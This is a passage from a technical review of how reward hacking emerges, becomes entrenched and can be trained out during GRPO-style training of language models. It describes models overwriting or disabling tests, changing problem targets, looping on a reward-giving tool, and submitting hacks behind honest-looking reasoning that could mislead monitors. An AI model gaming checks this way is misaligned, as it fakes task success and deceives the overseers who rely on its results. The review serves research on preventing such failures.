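The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the habit is more common in good responses than in poor ones. Habits with lower ratios generally took over later. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task also reinforces habits that accompany good answers, so a habit that tends to accompany poor answers gets little of this reinforcement. Six runs are few, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation that a rare exploit's growth depends mostly on what happens to the other outputs.

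Onset came earlier when the bonus was larger. For "feel free" and similar phrases, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Two of the eight combinations that Wang and colleagues tried, a friendly tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, never led to hacking. They suspect that the habits were too rare in those settings for the model to discover them in time. This would fit the limiting claim, but they report no base rates for the two habits, and competition from the real task could also explain the result.

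### Did the exploits appear before or after entropy fell?

None of these studies reports both entropy and the hack rate throughout the same run. Whether entropy collapses before or after the model discovers the exploit must therefore be inferred by comparing different models, tasks and training settings.

In the runs by Cui and colleagues, most of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 gradient steps. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) shows that the speed of the fall also depends on how much fine-tuning the model had before reinforcement learning. Between steps 10 and 400 of GRPO training, a measure called worst-token entropy fell by 37% in the policy with the least fine-tuning and by 78% in the policy with the most, with nearly all of the 78% drop coming before step 200.

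If entropy fell on a similar schedule in the reward hacking experiments, most of the exploits took over while it was still falling. The more common secret words took over in fewer than 20 steps, the friendly closings and favoured phrases in 68 to 116, and test overwriting in 80 to 100. The fixed format, at step 301, and self-praise, at steps 460 and 478, would have taken over after most of the drop in entropy. The comparison is rough because one batch of rollouts can supply several gradient steps, so the drop that Cui and colleagues observed may have come even sooner when measured in batches.

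But an exploit can take over long after the model first finds it. Wang and colleagues could calculate an odds ratio for self-praise only because it had already appeared in both good and poor responses in the first 60 steps, about 400 steps before it took over. Test overwriting and "Tuesday" probably also appeared within about the first 15 steps. In all these cases, the model had most likely sampled the exploit before entropy could fall far, so they do not show whether an entropy collapse would have kept the model from finding it.

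*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) comes closest to measuring both entropy and hacking in one experiment. It first trained three versions of a model on a fixed set of preferences, with different degrees of caution about departing from the model's existing behavior. It then trained each version against a learned reward and tracked its true accuracy on school math problems. The most cautious version started this second stage with the lowest entropy, lost more of it than the least cautious one, and suffered more damage from reward hacking. But the paper compares entropy only before and after the second stage, so the results can't show whether entropy fell before the hacking began.

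Even a complete record would need careful reading, because a takeover can itself raise entropy and then lower it, as in the earlier example with two programs. If entropy collapses after hacking begins, the hacking may have caused the collapse.

To test the limiting claim, researchers would need to find exploits that had not appeared in the rollouts when entropy fell, and check whether they appeared later. Deng and colleagues recorded the text of the rollouts at every step and plan to release the data. Other researchers could then count the different programs the model wrote at each step and see whether that number fell before or after the first hack.

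## Once an exploit has been rewarded, does falling entropy entrench it?

Falling entropy can help entrench an exploit, because a policy that produces little else has few chances to find something better. But an exploit that earns more reward than doing the task as intended would tend to dominate the policy's outputs anyway, and the published experiments do not separate the two causes.

The answer also depends on whether "entrench" means that the model hacks in most rollouts, that it sticks to one exploit when others would earn as much reward or more, or that it keeps hacking after the reward changes. There is good evidence of high hack rates, some evidence that models stick to one exploit, and very little evidence that low entropy makes an exploit harder to remove.

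### How a rewarded exploit spreads

On a hard problem, one rollout in a group of 16 might hack and earn a reward of 1 while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the hack gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. The update makes the hack more likely, so later groups tend to contain more hacks, which also get positive advantages.

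| Hacks in a group of 16 (the rest fail) | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none fail |

As hacks become more common, the advantage for each one shrinks, but the sum of the positive advantages rises before it falls. It is 3.87 with one hack, 8 with eight hacks, and 3.87 again with fifteen. The sum is largest when half of the rollouts are hacks, which is also where the variance of the hidden reward peaked in Prime Intellect's runs.

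If half of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1. A lone hack on a problem where every honest attempt fails has an advantage almost four times as large.

Part of that gap comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division. Without it, the lone hack would have an advantage of 0.94, and each success in an evenly split group would have 0.5. With the division, GRPO in effect maximises an arcsine function of the success rate p instead of p itself. The function's slope is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it is about five times as steep at a success rate of 1% as at 50%.

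### When every rollout hacks

When all 16 rollouts in a group hack successfully, every advantage is zero, although a KL penalty or updates from other prompts can still move the policy. If rollouts are independent and the hack rate is h, the chance of such a group is h^16.

| Hack rate | Chance that all 16 rollouts hack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The remaining groups give honest attempts little reinforcement, because a correct solution has a positive advantage only when another rollout in its group fails. If 15 rollouts hack and one solves the problem properly, all 16 earn the same reward, so the correct solution's advantage is zero. If the one honest attempt fails, its advantage is −3.87.

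These zero advantages do not require low entropy, since 16 rollouts could hack in 16 different ways and still earn identical rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, treats "advantage collapse" and entropy collapse as separate problems. It recommends addressing entropy collapse with measures such as a higher upper clipping limit or an entropy bonus. For advantage collapse, it recommends changing the data or the sampling, for example by using at least 16 rollouts per prompt or by discarding groups with identical rewards. Discarding a group in which every rollout hacks saves computation but does not increase the reward for honest work.

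Low entropy can produce identical rewards, because nearly identical rollouts usually succeed or fail together. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* describes a self-reinforcing cycle in models that had too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their rollouts became nearly identical, so rewards varied less within groups and the training signal faded. Those models mostly became stuck on failures. The same process could keep a model on a successful exploit by removing the honest attempts that might compete with it.

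### Can a policy settle on a worse action for good?

Zero advantages explain why learning stops, but not whether the policy has settled on the wrong behaviour. Researchers have studied this in *bandit* problems, where a policy repeatedly chooses one action from a fixed set and receives a reward. Whether the policy settles on the wrong action depends on how strongly each update favours the action it has just sampled.

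Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, examined the role of the baseline. Under the natural policy gradient, sampling an action with probability π changes its logit by

α(r − b) / π

where α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline. Their simplest problem had two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless action scores 1 above the baseline, so sampling it makes it more likely. The policy may then sample it again, which strengthens it further. In sets of 100 runs, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worthless action at three increasing step sizes.

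Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour and prove that the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this in this problem, because sampling either action then makes the better one more likely.

A similar pattern appeared in a small grid world with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Lower baselines made entropy fall faster, and the agent tended to get stuck on poor policies. With the lowest baseline, it reached no goal within the time limit. Entropy loss and premature commitment occurred together because the baseline caused both.

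Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* why some methods can recover and others may not. They consider a policy that samples the same action every time and ask how quickly that action's probability approaches 1. If the combined probability of all other actions falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of never sampling any of them in T steps is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows. If it falls as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, there is a 29% chance of never sampling another action, however long training lasts.

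The ordinary policy gradient behaves like the slower sequence, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The natural gradient without a baseline behaves like the faster one, as does the normalised gradient, which moves the parameters by the same distance however small the gradient is. These two methods learn faster than the ordinary gradient and reach the best action when the gradients are exact, but either can settle permanently on a worse action when actions are sampled.

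Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that the ordinary gradient with sampled actions converges to the best action with probability 1 if the learning rate is small and constant. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to any constant learning rate. For the natural gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the policy's average reward as the baseline restores convergence by making updates less aggressive.

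| Method, with sampled actions | Can it settle on a worse action for good? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | No | A separate logit for each action, no two actions with equal average reward, constant learning rate |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Yes | A separate logit for each action, positive rewards without noise |
| Normalised gradient | Yes | A separate logit for each action, positive rewards without noise |
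| Natural gradient, average reward as baseline | No | A separate logit for each action, rewards without noise |

Eventual convergence can still take a very long time. In the worst case that Mei and colleagues construct, convergence time is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. An honest solution that starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could take a thousand times as long to recover as one that starts at 1 in 100, even if it earns more reward than the exploit.

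GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which estimates the safer baseline, but it also divides by the standard deviation and clips its updates, so it does not match any row of the table. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that the division breaks convergence guarantees unless the standard deviation is 1 on every prompt. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proves that the division speeds up convergence under mild conditions. Ge also found that dividing improved training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

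The proofs also don't cover the shared parameters of a language model. The theory makes premature commitment plausible but doesn't establish how often GRPO causes it.

### When a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward

The convergence proofs for the ordinary gradient assume that no two actions earn the same average reward. Reward hacking often breaks this assumption, since a successful hack and a correct program can both earn 1. Mei and colleagues point out that the ordinary gradient then favours whichever action is already more likely. For two actions that both earn 1, each expected update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by

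e^(η(p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄))

where η is the learning rate, p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If p₁ is larger, the ratio grows.

For example, a policy might begin with a 30% chance of hacking, a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 60% chance of failing. If it follows the exact ordinary gradient until failures fall to 1%, it ends up hacking about 95% of the time and solving the problem about 4%. The ratio of hacking to solving rises from 3:1 to about 24:1. If the starting probabilities of hacking and solving were swapped, the policy would end up solving the problem about 95% of the time.

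Under the natural gradient, by contrast, the ratio of hacks to correct solutions stays at 3 to 1, and the policy ends up with 74% hacks and 25% correct.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the entrenchment claim. The action that gains an early lead wins, and the policy loses entropy as that action takes probability from an equally rewarded one. The same process entrenches honest solutions just as well if they lead. It also slows as failures disappear, because 1 − r̄ approaches zero.

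### Hacking in Countdown-Code

If an exploit earns more reward than solving the task as intended, settling on it is ordinary convergence, because the training algorithm has found the best action under the given reward. *Countdown-Code* describes an environment where this appears to have happened.

In each problem, the model must combine a few whole numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the function that checks it, and it returns edited versions of both. It can therefore change the problem or replace the check. During training, the model is rewarded if the returned check passes, and it also gets a basic reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately tested each answer against the original problem but did not use the result in training.

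They trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without earlier fine-tuning. The other six mostly became better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the returned check, and about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The models almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% during training and were over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

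In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, correct solutions became less common as hacking spread. The reward explains this without entropy, because hacking could earn it more often than solving the problems. When the same reinforcement learning was repeated without hacks in the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never hacked and solved about 78% of the problems, whereas replacing the check with one that always passes would have earned the reward every time.

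The clean run is thus the better candidate for premature commitment, because the policy kept to honest solutions even though the loophole was open throughout and the exploit would have earned more reward. Roughly 190 examples raised the hack rate from almost zero to 96%. This shows how much the outcome can depend on the model's behavior before reinforcement learning, but *Countdown-Code* reports no entropy curves that would link the outcome to entropy collapse.

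A further experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, shares of 5, 10 and 20% all led to a hack rate of about 80%, and the larger shares only made hacking start sooner, as ordinary convergence predicts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hack rate plateaued at about 19% with the 5% share but reached 45 to 52% with the larger shares. Qwen's final hack rate seems to have depended on the starting point, as the entrenchment claim predicts, although longer training might have closed the gap.

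### Did the policy collapse onto one exploit?

The researchers examined two models' hacks in detail. They compared *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token, with sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens from the policy's own probabilities.

| Model | Hack rate, greedy | Hack rate, temperature 1 | Main exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned first | 96.3% | 85.0% | Disabling the check, in over 99.9% of hacks |
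| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, not fine-tuned | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changing the target, in 100% of hacks |

In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The larger model replaced the check with one that always returned True. The smaller model could not reach 57, so it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

The larger model in *Countdown-Code* hacked 11 percentage points more under greedy decoding than under sampling. *Countdown-Code* suggests that this shows a form of mode collapse, with the model's probability concentrated on a single stereotyped response. The gap does not support this reading well, because a fully collapsed policy would give almost the same outputs under both methods. The larger model still gave noticeable probability to other responses, some of which may have been badly formatted files.

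By the same reasoning, the smaller model looks more collapsed, since its two rates are nearly equal. It may have responded to each problem in nearly the same way every time, hacking on about 60% of them and not on the rest. But we can't confirm this from an average over problems, because sampling could have added hacks on some problems and removed them on others. Repeated samples for each problem would be better evidence.

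The breakdown of exploits is stronger evidence of concentration, because each model used essentially one exploit even at a temperature of 1. For the larger model, fine-tuning may have established this preference before reinforcement learning began, since o4-mini's hacks included changes to the check. The smaller model, which had not been trained on such examples, settled on an exploit that still required correct arithmetic, although disabling the check would have required none. Its policy may have kept to an inferior exploit, but *Countdown-Code* doesn't report how likely either exploit was at the start.

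Lyu and colleagues' run with two planted exploits is a clearer case, because the model kept using the one the judge accepted less readily.

A model that used one exploit in training can still use others. *Countdown-Code* also tested its larger model on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Of the model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were hacks before any of this training and 38% were hacks afterwards. These hacks hard-coded expected answers rather than disabling the check, so the model had apparently learned a more general tendency to cheat.

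### Does collapse cause hacking, or hacking cause collapse?

In some cases the exploit seems to come before the fall in entropy. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research and build slide presentations over up to 35 turns. One tool reviewed the slides without changing them and always returned success, so each use earned a reward of 0.01. More useful actions could fail, which brought a penalty of 0.02.

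After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of its presentations. After 300, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool on the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The average training reward rose for most of this decline.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam conclude that reward hacking caused the model's behaviour to collapse onto a single tool, whereas the entrenchment claim is that falling entropy causes the hacking to persist. They infer this from the rewards and the model's actions, and report no entropy measurements. They also attribute the collapse to the absence of a KL penalty and to using only two rollouts per group. With two rollouts, any difference in reward, however small, gives advantages of +1 and −1.

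This exploit was probably not the best policy available. Calling the review tool 35 times earned 0.35, whereas a presentation of the quality the model had reached at step 200 would have earned about 0.7 for quality alone. Unlike disabling the check in *Countdown-Code*, the review loop therefore looks like commitment to an inferior action.

When a reward measures agreement among a model's answers, uniform output can itself be the exploit, rather than a cause or side effect of one. Some methods train a model without known answers by rewarding whichever answer is most common among its own rollouts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warn that a model can earn full reward under such a method by answering "0" to every mathematical problem, because all its rollouts then agree.

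### Does low entropy make an exploit harder to remove?

A high hack rate does not by itself mean that a model would resist change. In one *Countdown-Code* experiment, the training prompt told the models to use the loophole, and they did so almost every time. When the researchers removed that instruction, hacking nearly disappeared.

The strongest evidence of a policy becoming stuck comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which trained agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. The agents earned a reward of 10 for completing a task. They also predicted what they would observe next, and received a bonus when their predictions improved, up to a total of 0.1 per attempt.

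When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus could account for most of the remaining differences in reward, and GRPO magnified those differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The agents learned to keep their surroundings predictable. They came to predict them perfectly, but used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. This behaviour earned far less reward than doing the tasks would have, so the agents had not simply converged on the best action. When Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter agent without the division from the start, it completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 1.0% in the run that kept the division.

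Removing the division after the collapse did not help. Wang resumed one run that had been stuck for 70 steps, and all 11 later checkpoints still had a success rate of zero. Reducing the bonus to zero after the decline began did not restore the agent either.

However, entropy had risen again at all three model sizes, to between 0.39 and 0.52, so low token entropy did not keep the agents stuck. A better explanation is that no attempt succeeded, so training had no success to reinforce.

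Falling entropy may have helped put the agents in this state, since Wang's rule for predicting the collapse includes an earlier decline in entropy. But the rule also requires near-perfect predictions and very long attempts, and it doesn't show that the decline caused the collapse.

Low entropy did not always prevent change. In another of Wang's runs, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the predictions as a separate task instead of receiving a bonus for them. Its entropy fell to 0.04, but its success rate then rose from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72. The additional training may have helped it escape, so this run doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

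## Can a model that has settled on an exploit be trained out of it?

Training can sharply reduce an established exploit, at least while the model still solves some problems honestly. In the most direct experiment, switching to the true reward cut the hack rate from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But the model could still recognise the exploits, and hacking returned quickly when the loopholes reopened. Recovery should be harder for a policy that hacks in nearly every rollout, because it may produce no honest solutions for training to reinforce.

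### Waiting for an honest success

Suppose a developer repairs the tests partway through a run in which every rollout hacks. All the rollouts now earn 0, so the reward gives no signal until a rollout solves a problem honestly. If each step has N rollouts and each rollout has a probability q of being an honest success, the average wait is

1 / (N·q) steps

The table uses N = 256.

| Rate of honest successes | Average wait for the first | Chance of one within 200 steps |
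|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 steps | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,906 steps | 5% |

As with a rare exploit, policy entropy is too coarse a measure to predict the wait.

Once the loophole is closed, a lone honest success gets as large an advantage as a lone hack did before, but it produces only one update. If 1 in 10,000 answers were an honest success, the policy would produce about 0.03 successes per step. Unplanted degenerate answers appeared about as often in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, and they never took over in 300 steps. The honest solution would face less competition, though, since nothing else would earn the reward.

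A policy with a high hack rate can still produce an honest success within a few steps. If it hacks in 99% of rollouts and solves the problem in a fifth of the others, 0.2% of rollouts are honest successes, or about one every two steps.

Honest successes also tend to come from the easier problems, so these can restart training before the hard ones do. Groups with no success are common even in ordinary training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that all 16 rollouts failed in nearly 45% of groups early in one run and in about 35% at the end, while the other groups could still supply a signal. All problems share the model's parameters, so learning to solve the easy ones again could also reduce hacking on the hard ones.

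A KL penalty can move the policy while the advantages are zero, but this may not help. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a Qwen model began filling every completion with random numbers up to the 256-token limit. All the completions earned the same reward, so only the KL penalty still affected the policy. It quickly pulled the policy back towards the reference model, but the advantages stayed at zero and the model did not improve.

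Partial credit can prevent the stall but still reinforce the wrong behaviour. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO gives a failed rollout a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group average. Suppose the repaired tests reject all 16 programs in a group, but 12 compile and earn 0.5 for that, while the other 4 earn 0. Each of the 12 gets an advantage of +0.58, even if it contains the old exploit.

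*NGRPO* (2025) proposes a way to learn from groups in which every rollout fails. It calculates advantages as if the group had one more rollout, which received the highest possible reward. In a group of eight failures, each would then have an advantage of about −0.33. After a loophole closes, this would push the policy away from the exploit even before any rollout succeeds. But the probability taken from the exploit could go to other kinds of failure. *NGRPO* also deals with ordinary wrong answers rather than closed loopholes.

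### Switching to the true reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the reward partway through training, after the model had learned to hack. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early with a success signal, or add a configuration file that changes the test results. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete suite but no more than 10% of a complete one.

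The researchers also measured how well the model understood the gap between the two test suites. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete suite but failed the complete one, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

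This understanding developed in stages before hacking became common. The model's assessment of correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its predictions about the evaluator at step 47, and its reasoning about exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164.

The probe score also helped predict hacking. Twenty steps later, the hack rate averaged 37% among checkpoints that had hacked in under 5% of rollouts but had high probe scores, compared with 25% among checkpoints that had hacked in 15 to 30% of rollouts but had low scores. A developer who monitored the score might therefore be able to close a loophole before the exploit became established.

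At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward, without telling it that the reward had changed.

| Reward after step 180 | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward | Hack rate of 6% after 20 steps, and later 3% |
| Only the equality loophole open | 61% of rollouts used it after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration-file loophole open | 54% used it after 60 steps |
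| Only the early-exit loophole open | 49% used it after 60 steps |
| Random reward | Hack-like programs in 4 to 7% of rollouts |

Under the true reward, the share of programs that passed both test suites recovered towards 49%. When one loophole stayed open, hacking shifted to it, and it accounted for 85 to 91% of the remaining hacks. Reasoning about the open loophole became more common 12 to 17 steps before its use did. The policy could therefore abandon an exploit it had settled on, but closing most of the loopholes did not stop it hacking.

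Training on the true reward barely changed the probe score, which was 0.74 at the switch and 0.71 at the end. When the researchers restored the original reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

They suggest that the faster return reflects what the model had kept, but the remaining hacks may also explain much of it. To go from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, the odds of a hack must grow by about 11% per step. At that rate, an exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would need about 75 steps to reach 25%. A high probe score doesn't imply an intention to cheat, because a careful programmer who never cheats could answer all three questions well.

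Random rewards did lower the score, from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, but they give the model no reason to solve problems, so they are not a practical remedy. The researchers also removed the directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy, which was 59% instead of 61%. However, the model failed the flawed tests more often.

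This experiment avoided the stall described above because the reward gave credit for each test passed and, at a hack rate of 40%, there is less than a one in a million chance that all 16 rollouts in a group hack. The results are good evidence that training can suppress hacking in a policy that still does other things, but they don't show what would happen to a policy that hacks almost every time.

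### Exploits that fail and then return

An exploit can also fade while the loophole is still open. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. As in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the models could overwrite run_tests(). A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

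Both models tried to overwrite the tests in a large share of rollouts from the first step. Most attempts failed because the new tests still contained real checks that the model's program could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems instead, with little success. They then went back to overwriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and hacking dominated the rest of the run. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

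Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to too little reward for honest solutions. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking returned sooner.

A model can therefore abandon an unrewarded exploit within about ten steps, but solving the task honestly has to earn enough reward to keep the model from finding a better exploit. But the first exploit had not yet dominated the policy, so it was probably easier to train out than an established one.

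Closing loopholes one after another can fail to stop a model from exploiting its reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated repeated patching in five environments over 100 training iterations. Scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes found kept rising to the end. Many patches prohibited only the visible form of an exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism more subtly. Exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function.

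*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes models that learned to hack, lost the behaviour and learned it again. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, were using open models to try to reproduce Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to hack in training can also behave badly in unrelated situations.

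The researchers trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) on competitive programming problems with the same three loopholes as in the study by Beigi and colleagues. They removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one attempt. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and correctly formatted reasoning earned 1. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a separate upper clipping limit, and skipped groups in which all rollouts earned the same reward.

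In the hinted setting, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack with most of the KL penalty coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

In the unhinted setting, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with prompts that did not mention the exploits. Both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two random seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did with either.

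The GPT-OSS models apparently learned about the exploits but seldom tried them. Before reinforcement learning, most of the fine-tuned models hacked very rarely without hints. When the researchers accidentally combined the synthetic documents with the hinted prompt, all four models learned to hack. They report needing a higher upper clipping limit and larger groups to produce hacking without hints. This agrees with the limiting claim, since both changes help a model learn from rare outputs, but it doesn't show that falling entropy had made the exploits rare.

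In several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward fell to nearly zero, and then it learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The clearest example was the larger Olmo model on another set of programming problems. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern and do not know whether it is merely a fault in the training.

Correct solutions would have earned the full reward, so the model had not returned to honest work when its reward fell. If correctly formatted reasoning still earned a point in these runs, the model must have stopped producing that too, which suggests a more general breakdown. Li, Im and Li described a similar cycle in agents, in which entropy surged and the policy then concentrated again, but nobody has shown that this happened here. Whatever the cause, the model did not keep an exploit that had earned it high reward, and losing the exploit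 brought no lasting benefit while the loophole remained open.

In the attempted reproduction, hacking was common, but bad behaviour on other tests was inconsistent. In two comparisons, a stronger KL penalty made models more likely to reason as if they were solving the problem and then submit a hack. A developer who looks for hacking only in the model's reasoning could therefore wrongly conclude that the hacking had stopped.

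### How much honest ability remains?

Wu and Tang tested their trained models on problems with the loophole closed, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a policy that hacks often might recover. They measured the hack rate separately, with the loophole open.

| Model and training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
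| Phi-4-mini, loophole | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, loophole and penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, loophole | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, loophole and penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |

Phi-4-mini hacked almost every time it could, yet it still solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems when it could not overwrite the tests. If it solved the training problems at the same rate, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about three correct solutions, so training would not stall for long after the loophole was closed.

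One likely reason is that a program that overwrites the tests can still contain a real attempt at the problem, which the repaired tests would then check. A program that returns stored answers contains no such attempt. A model should therefore recover more easily from exploits it adds to its solution than from exploits that replace the solution.

The penalty in the table relies on a direction in the model's activations. Wu and Tang found this direction by comparing sentences about taking shortcuts with matched sentences about doing the work properly. During training, they reduced the reward of rollouts that scored above their group's average along it. A simpler penalty, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether each rollout was a hack, led to hack rates of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama.

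In *Countdown-Code*, reward penalties also kept hacking below 20% in a model that earlier fine-tuning had primed to hack, while the model's true performance improved. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other tasks, including HumanEval, where it fell from 38% to 15%. Like the monitors that Wong and colleagues used against test overwriting, these penalties were in place before hacking could dominate. The results are therefore evidence that developers can prevent hacking, but they don't show whether developers can remove it once a policy has settled on it.

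### Are the displaced solutions lost or only unused?

A policy might stop producing a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished between these explanations using the same kind of number puzzle as *Countdown-Code*, but without a loophole. They used a program to list every valid solution, then grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are in the same group because both start with "4 ×".

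Qwen2.5-3B was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. Between steps 50 and 275, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a series of GRPO checkpoints from another developer, this second measure fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

Most of the missing solutions were still within the model's ability. Without help, the step-275 model completed a solution from a chosen group in 1.8% of attempts. When the researchers wrote the opening for it, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate rose to 21.2%. With the same help, the step-50 model's rate was 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while it was ceasing to start them.

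At step 50, the model had used 28 openings that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the later model completed valid solutions in 52.9% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for the earlier one. The difference is within the margin of error, but the later model had not lost the ability to finish solutions from these openings.

Zhou and Li write the chance that a group of G rollouts contains a rewarded solution with a given opening as

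1 − (1 − qμ)^G

where q is now the probability that the model starts with that opening and μ is the probability that it then succeeds. If the same holds for honest solutions displaced by an exploit, μ may still be high when q is tiny, and the long wait for an honest success would come mostly from q.

Suppose a policy starts an honest solution in 1 of 100,000 rollouts and completes a fifth of those it starts. With 256 rollouts per step, the average wait for a success would be about 1,950 steps. If the developer supplied the opening of an honest solution in 16 rollouts of every step, about three would succeed in the first step. The update would also have to make the policy more likely to write the opening itself, or the policy could stop solving the problem once the developer stopped supplying it.

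Zhou and Li did not test exploits, and the comparison may be too optimistic. All the solutions in their experiment earned reward, so training kept strengthening the arithmetic they all needed. A model that earns its reward by overwriting tests gets much less practice at solving problems. Phi-4-mini's lower HumanEval score after training with the loophole could mean that the model lost some ability or that it was still hacking.

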